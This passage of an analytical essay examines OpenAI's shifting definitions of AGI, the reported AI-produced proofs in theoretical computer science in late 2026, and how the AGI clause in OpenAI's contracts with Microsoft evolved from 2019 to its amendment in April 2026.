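Altman proposed something closer to a test in the FT interview. He said that Newton could not have invented calculus by reading more textbooks. He thought models were in the same position, and that the missing idea was how to generate new knowledge. He applied nearly the same standard to Astra at a preview for customers. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him there as expecting it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

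Opinion on Astra was divided at first. Ben Goertzel, who helped coin the term AGI, tried it and told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Within six weeks, OpenAI had released two results in theoretical computer science that no person had achieved.

On 6 October, OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes the proof and reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said it introduces a completely new construction.

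On 26 October OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that the refutation came with a proof, which the program Lean had checked step by step.

The refutation is an especially good answer to Altman's point about textbooks. Researchers had built many results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so a model that only absorbed the literature would have absorbed the mistake too. There is also evidence against the possibility that a person supplied the crucial idea and left the AI to fill in the details. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no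 human input.

If the test is whether AI can produce important knowledge that nobody had before, AI has passed it in mathematics. A stricter reader of the Newton example could also require new concepts that lead to new questions. People had posed both questions years before AI answered them, while Newton's calculus let mathematicians and physicists ask questions that nobody could have stated before. It will take years for users of the October 2026 constructions to find out whether they lead to new questions in the same way.

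Neither reading settles whether AGI has arrived. In 2023 Altman described the generation of new knowledge as the largest missing piece, but a system that can do this may still lack the other pieces. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, whereas no program can check in the same way whether a manager made the right hire or a nurse noticed the right symptom. The Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and proving theorems is a tiny part of that work. The two results look like Level 4 on the five-level scale, but they provide little evidence about Level 5.

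### Thresholds, directions and the phrase

Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is, which discussions of AGI often conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A definition of AGI sets a threshold if it specifies how general and how intelligent a system must be, but not if it only describes the direction of progress.

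| Wording | How general | How capable | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | A threshold |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) | "Generally" | Smarter than humans | A threshold, loosely placed |
| Newton remark (2023) | One ability, in any field | Produces new knowledge | A threshold for that ability |
| Five-level scale (2024) | Widens from conversation to a whole organization | Fixed only at Level 2 | A direction, with steps |
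| *Reflections* (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Neither |
| *Three Observations* (2025) | Many fields | Human level | Mostly a direction |
| Brockman's "spiritual concept" (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Neither |
| "Magic intelligence in the sky" (2023) | Not stated | Not stated | Neither |

Altman's phrase includes no comparison with people, no range of tasks and no progression from weaker systems to stronger ones. Brockman's "spiritual concept" also lacks all three. He used it to answer a direct question about whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, whereas Altman was describing a product.

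## What did AGI mean in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft?

In the FT interview, Altman hoped Microsoft would help pay for the compute OpenAI needed "between here and AGI". The agreements then in force gave Microsoft a licence to what OpenAI built before reaching AGI, but no rights to AGI itself. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Once the board declared a system to be AGI, Microsoft could no longer count on selling that system or building on it.

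### The clause of 2019

The AGI clause dates from July 2019, when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. OpenAI announced that month that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It defines AGI in the Charter's words, with one small change, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

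The Charter refers to "systems", so specialised programs might together meet its definition. The contract refers to "a highly autonomous system", which, read strictly, requires a single system that does most of the work itself.

OpenAI said on its website that the six directors of its nonprofit would determine when OpenAI had "attained AGI", and that such a system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Fanatical Futurist (2023) quoted the page in the month of the interview. Intellectual property (IP) here includes trained models, code and research methods. A fuller quotation in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* shows that the board was to use the contract's definition of AGI.

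Willison writes that the arrival of AGI would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. But the website's wording excludes only the AGI system and leaves the terms for earlier technology in place. Even so, Microsoft would have had only OpenAI's older models to sell, while OpenAI could have offered AGI to Microsoft's competitors or withheld it from everyone.

The clause had a public purpose. The Decoder says it was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company, and *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* mentions preventing commercial exploitation or abuse. Giving the decision to a nonprofit board made sense for that purpose. But the nonprofit also controlled a business that would gain from a declaration of AGI, and Fortune (2025) notes that people saw the board's power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's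 rights.

The contract also inherited the ambiguities in the Charter's definition of AGI. The definition would not settle whether a system was AGI if it outperformed people at most work measured by wages but not by hours. The board could count wages, call the system AGI and withhold it from Microsoft. Microsoft could count hours and reply that the system was not yet AGI, so it was the kind of product Microsoft had paid to license.

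### A threshold of $100 billion

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the two companies made AGI harder to declare. They did not disclose the new terms, but The Information reported them in December 2024, from documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. In the passage Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

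So the $100 billion figure came from a limit on what investors could earn. Evidence from the Musk trial suggests why Microsoft would have liked it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning documents from early 2023 that set a target of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested. The $100 billion also covered other early investors, so the two figures measure different things, but they are close enough to suggest that AGI under the contract would arrive at roughly the point where Microsoft could collect the return it wanted.

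That protected Microsoft against an early declaration and bound OpenAI for longer. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse", because OpenAI could not seek a better computing deal with Amazon or Google. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

If profit had been the whole test, it would sometimes have given a different result from the Charter definition. A system that could only design drugs could earn $100 billion and count as AGI. A system that outperformed people at every job could fail the test because OpenAI gave it away. It could also fail because of competition. If several companies had equally good systems, they might push the price down to little more than the cost of running them, and even a system that did most of the world's work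 would earn its owner very little.

But the test probably required more than profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the $100 billion as an addition to the older requirement that a system outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The words "only when" in The Information's account fit this reading. The drug designer would then fail the test however much it earned, because it isn't general enough.

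The free system is harder to judge because of the word "ability". A surgeon who works for a charity is able to earn a surgeon's salary, and a system that OpenAI gives away may likewise be able to earn $100 billion. The system in the price war is not able to earn that much, so it would still fail.

The word "ability" also makes the threshold less exact than it looks, because it requires a forecast of what a system could earn rather than a check of what it has earned. The passage Willison reproduces sets no time limit. A product that made $2 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 50 years, and it is unclear whether OpenAI could say today that it has that ability.

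### Two chief executives and one definition

By mid-2025 Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI was refusing, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). Altman was suggesting that AGI was close. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy.

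Each man's position suited his company. An early date for AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations, whereas Nadella's test would preserve Microsoft's rights for as long as the world economy kept growing at about its usual pace. Nadella may have been sincere, and economic growth can at least be measured. But it would be a poor trigger for a contract, because a recession or a slow regulator could hold growth down for years after AGI existed.

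Arab News describes Microsoft's access to AGI as void under the terms at the time, but six months earlier a source had told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If the source was right, Microsoft had less to lose than the quarrel suggested.

### The expert panel of October 2025

The two companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025 and each published the same account of it. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) lists what depended on the panel's verdict:

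- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's exclusive licence, and its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, would also last until AGI.

The most important change was to the licence, which gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, now including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". In 2019 the clause existed to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence, but from October 2025 reaching AGI would mostly affect money, exclusivity and access to research.

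The loss of research access would also have been limited, because the companies defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models. That definition excluded model architecture, trained weights and the code for running and adapting models, all of which Microsoft would have kept.

Both companies also gained some freedom. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the earlier contract had reportedly barred it from doing until 2030. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power, though the companies set these well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. After the deal, Microsoft held about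 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion, so it would benefit from AGI as a shareholder even while losing its share of the revenue.

The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI's board, but the companies did not publish the standard the panel would apply. In their statement, they did not name its members or explain who would appoint them. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the arrangement with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass hurricane risk to investors. Some early bonds had vague triggers, and one led to a five-year legal fight over a 2008 storm. Issuers have since moved to triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly tie payments to US regulatory approval by a certain date.

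An expert panel is more like the drug regulator than the wind gauge, because its verdict would stand even if people disagreed with it. But a drug company knows in advance what evidence the regulator wants. OpenAI's investors had no published way to estimate what evidence would satisfy the panel, though much depended on its verdict. Reuters puts the revenue share at about 20 per cent and notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

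Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. The remark had no visible effect on the contract. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not include the definition.

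### The amendment of April 2026

Two months later, the companies announced an amended agreement. Microsoft (2026) lists the terms in five points, none of which mentions AGI. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The table compares the two published accounts.

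| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Cloud services for OpenAI's API | Azure only, until AGI | Any provider |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
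| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |

Willison took the words about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer had any effect. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows the company's business, read them the same way. Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft no longer needed to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI before working out its obligations.

The published terms support them on the licence, the payments and the choice of cloud provider, which now run to fixed dates or have no condition attached. They don't quite prove that the whole clause has gone, because the companies said nothing about research methods. The amended contract could still contain a panel whose verdict would end Microsoft's access to those methods before 2030. This is unlikely, because Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that the term AGI no longer triggered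 anything in a contract. OpenAI's *Our structure* also no longer gives the board the job of determining when the company has attained AGI.

AGI may also have had a role in OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in the February funding round, and Reuters cites a report by The Information that a large part of that money could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. After the round, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that stopped at AGI, which he called a "near-term thing". His statement doesn't rule out a payment that is due once OpenAI achieves AGI. Brockman's answer would rule it out if he meant every contract, but he may have been thinking only of Microsoft.

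### A legal trigger or a scientific claim?

Willison's basic case for a threshold like $100 billion in profit is that companies signing an agreement that depends on AGI need "something a little more concrete" than the Charter. A judge would have to settle the ambiguities in the Charter's definition before applying it, while the profit test would at least provide a number to start from.

The objection is that the number has nothing to do with intelligence. It came from what OpenAI had promised its early investors. If OpenAI had promised them half as much, the same machine could have qualified as AGI at half the profit. On this view, which Thurrott's headline sums up as "Profits, Not Intelligence", the companies defined AGI by what investors would be paid instead of by what machines can do.

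The objection holds against the profit test as a general definition of AGI. It is a weaker criticism of the contract, because lawyers often define a word for a single document without claiming that anyone else should use it that way. The 2019 version wasn't a purely scientific test either, since it already measured a system against "economically valuable work".

The profit test did more to undermine the clause's original purpose. If the clause was meant to keep one profit-driven company from owning a world-changing technology, it had to take effect when the technology became powerful. Under the 2023 terms, it would not have taken effect until the technology could also earn the early investors, including Microsoft, the maximum return they were allowed.
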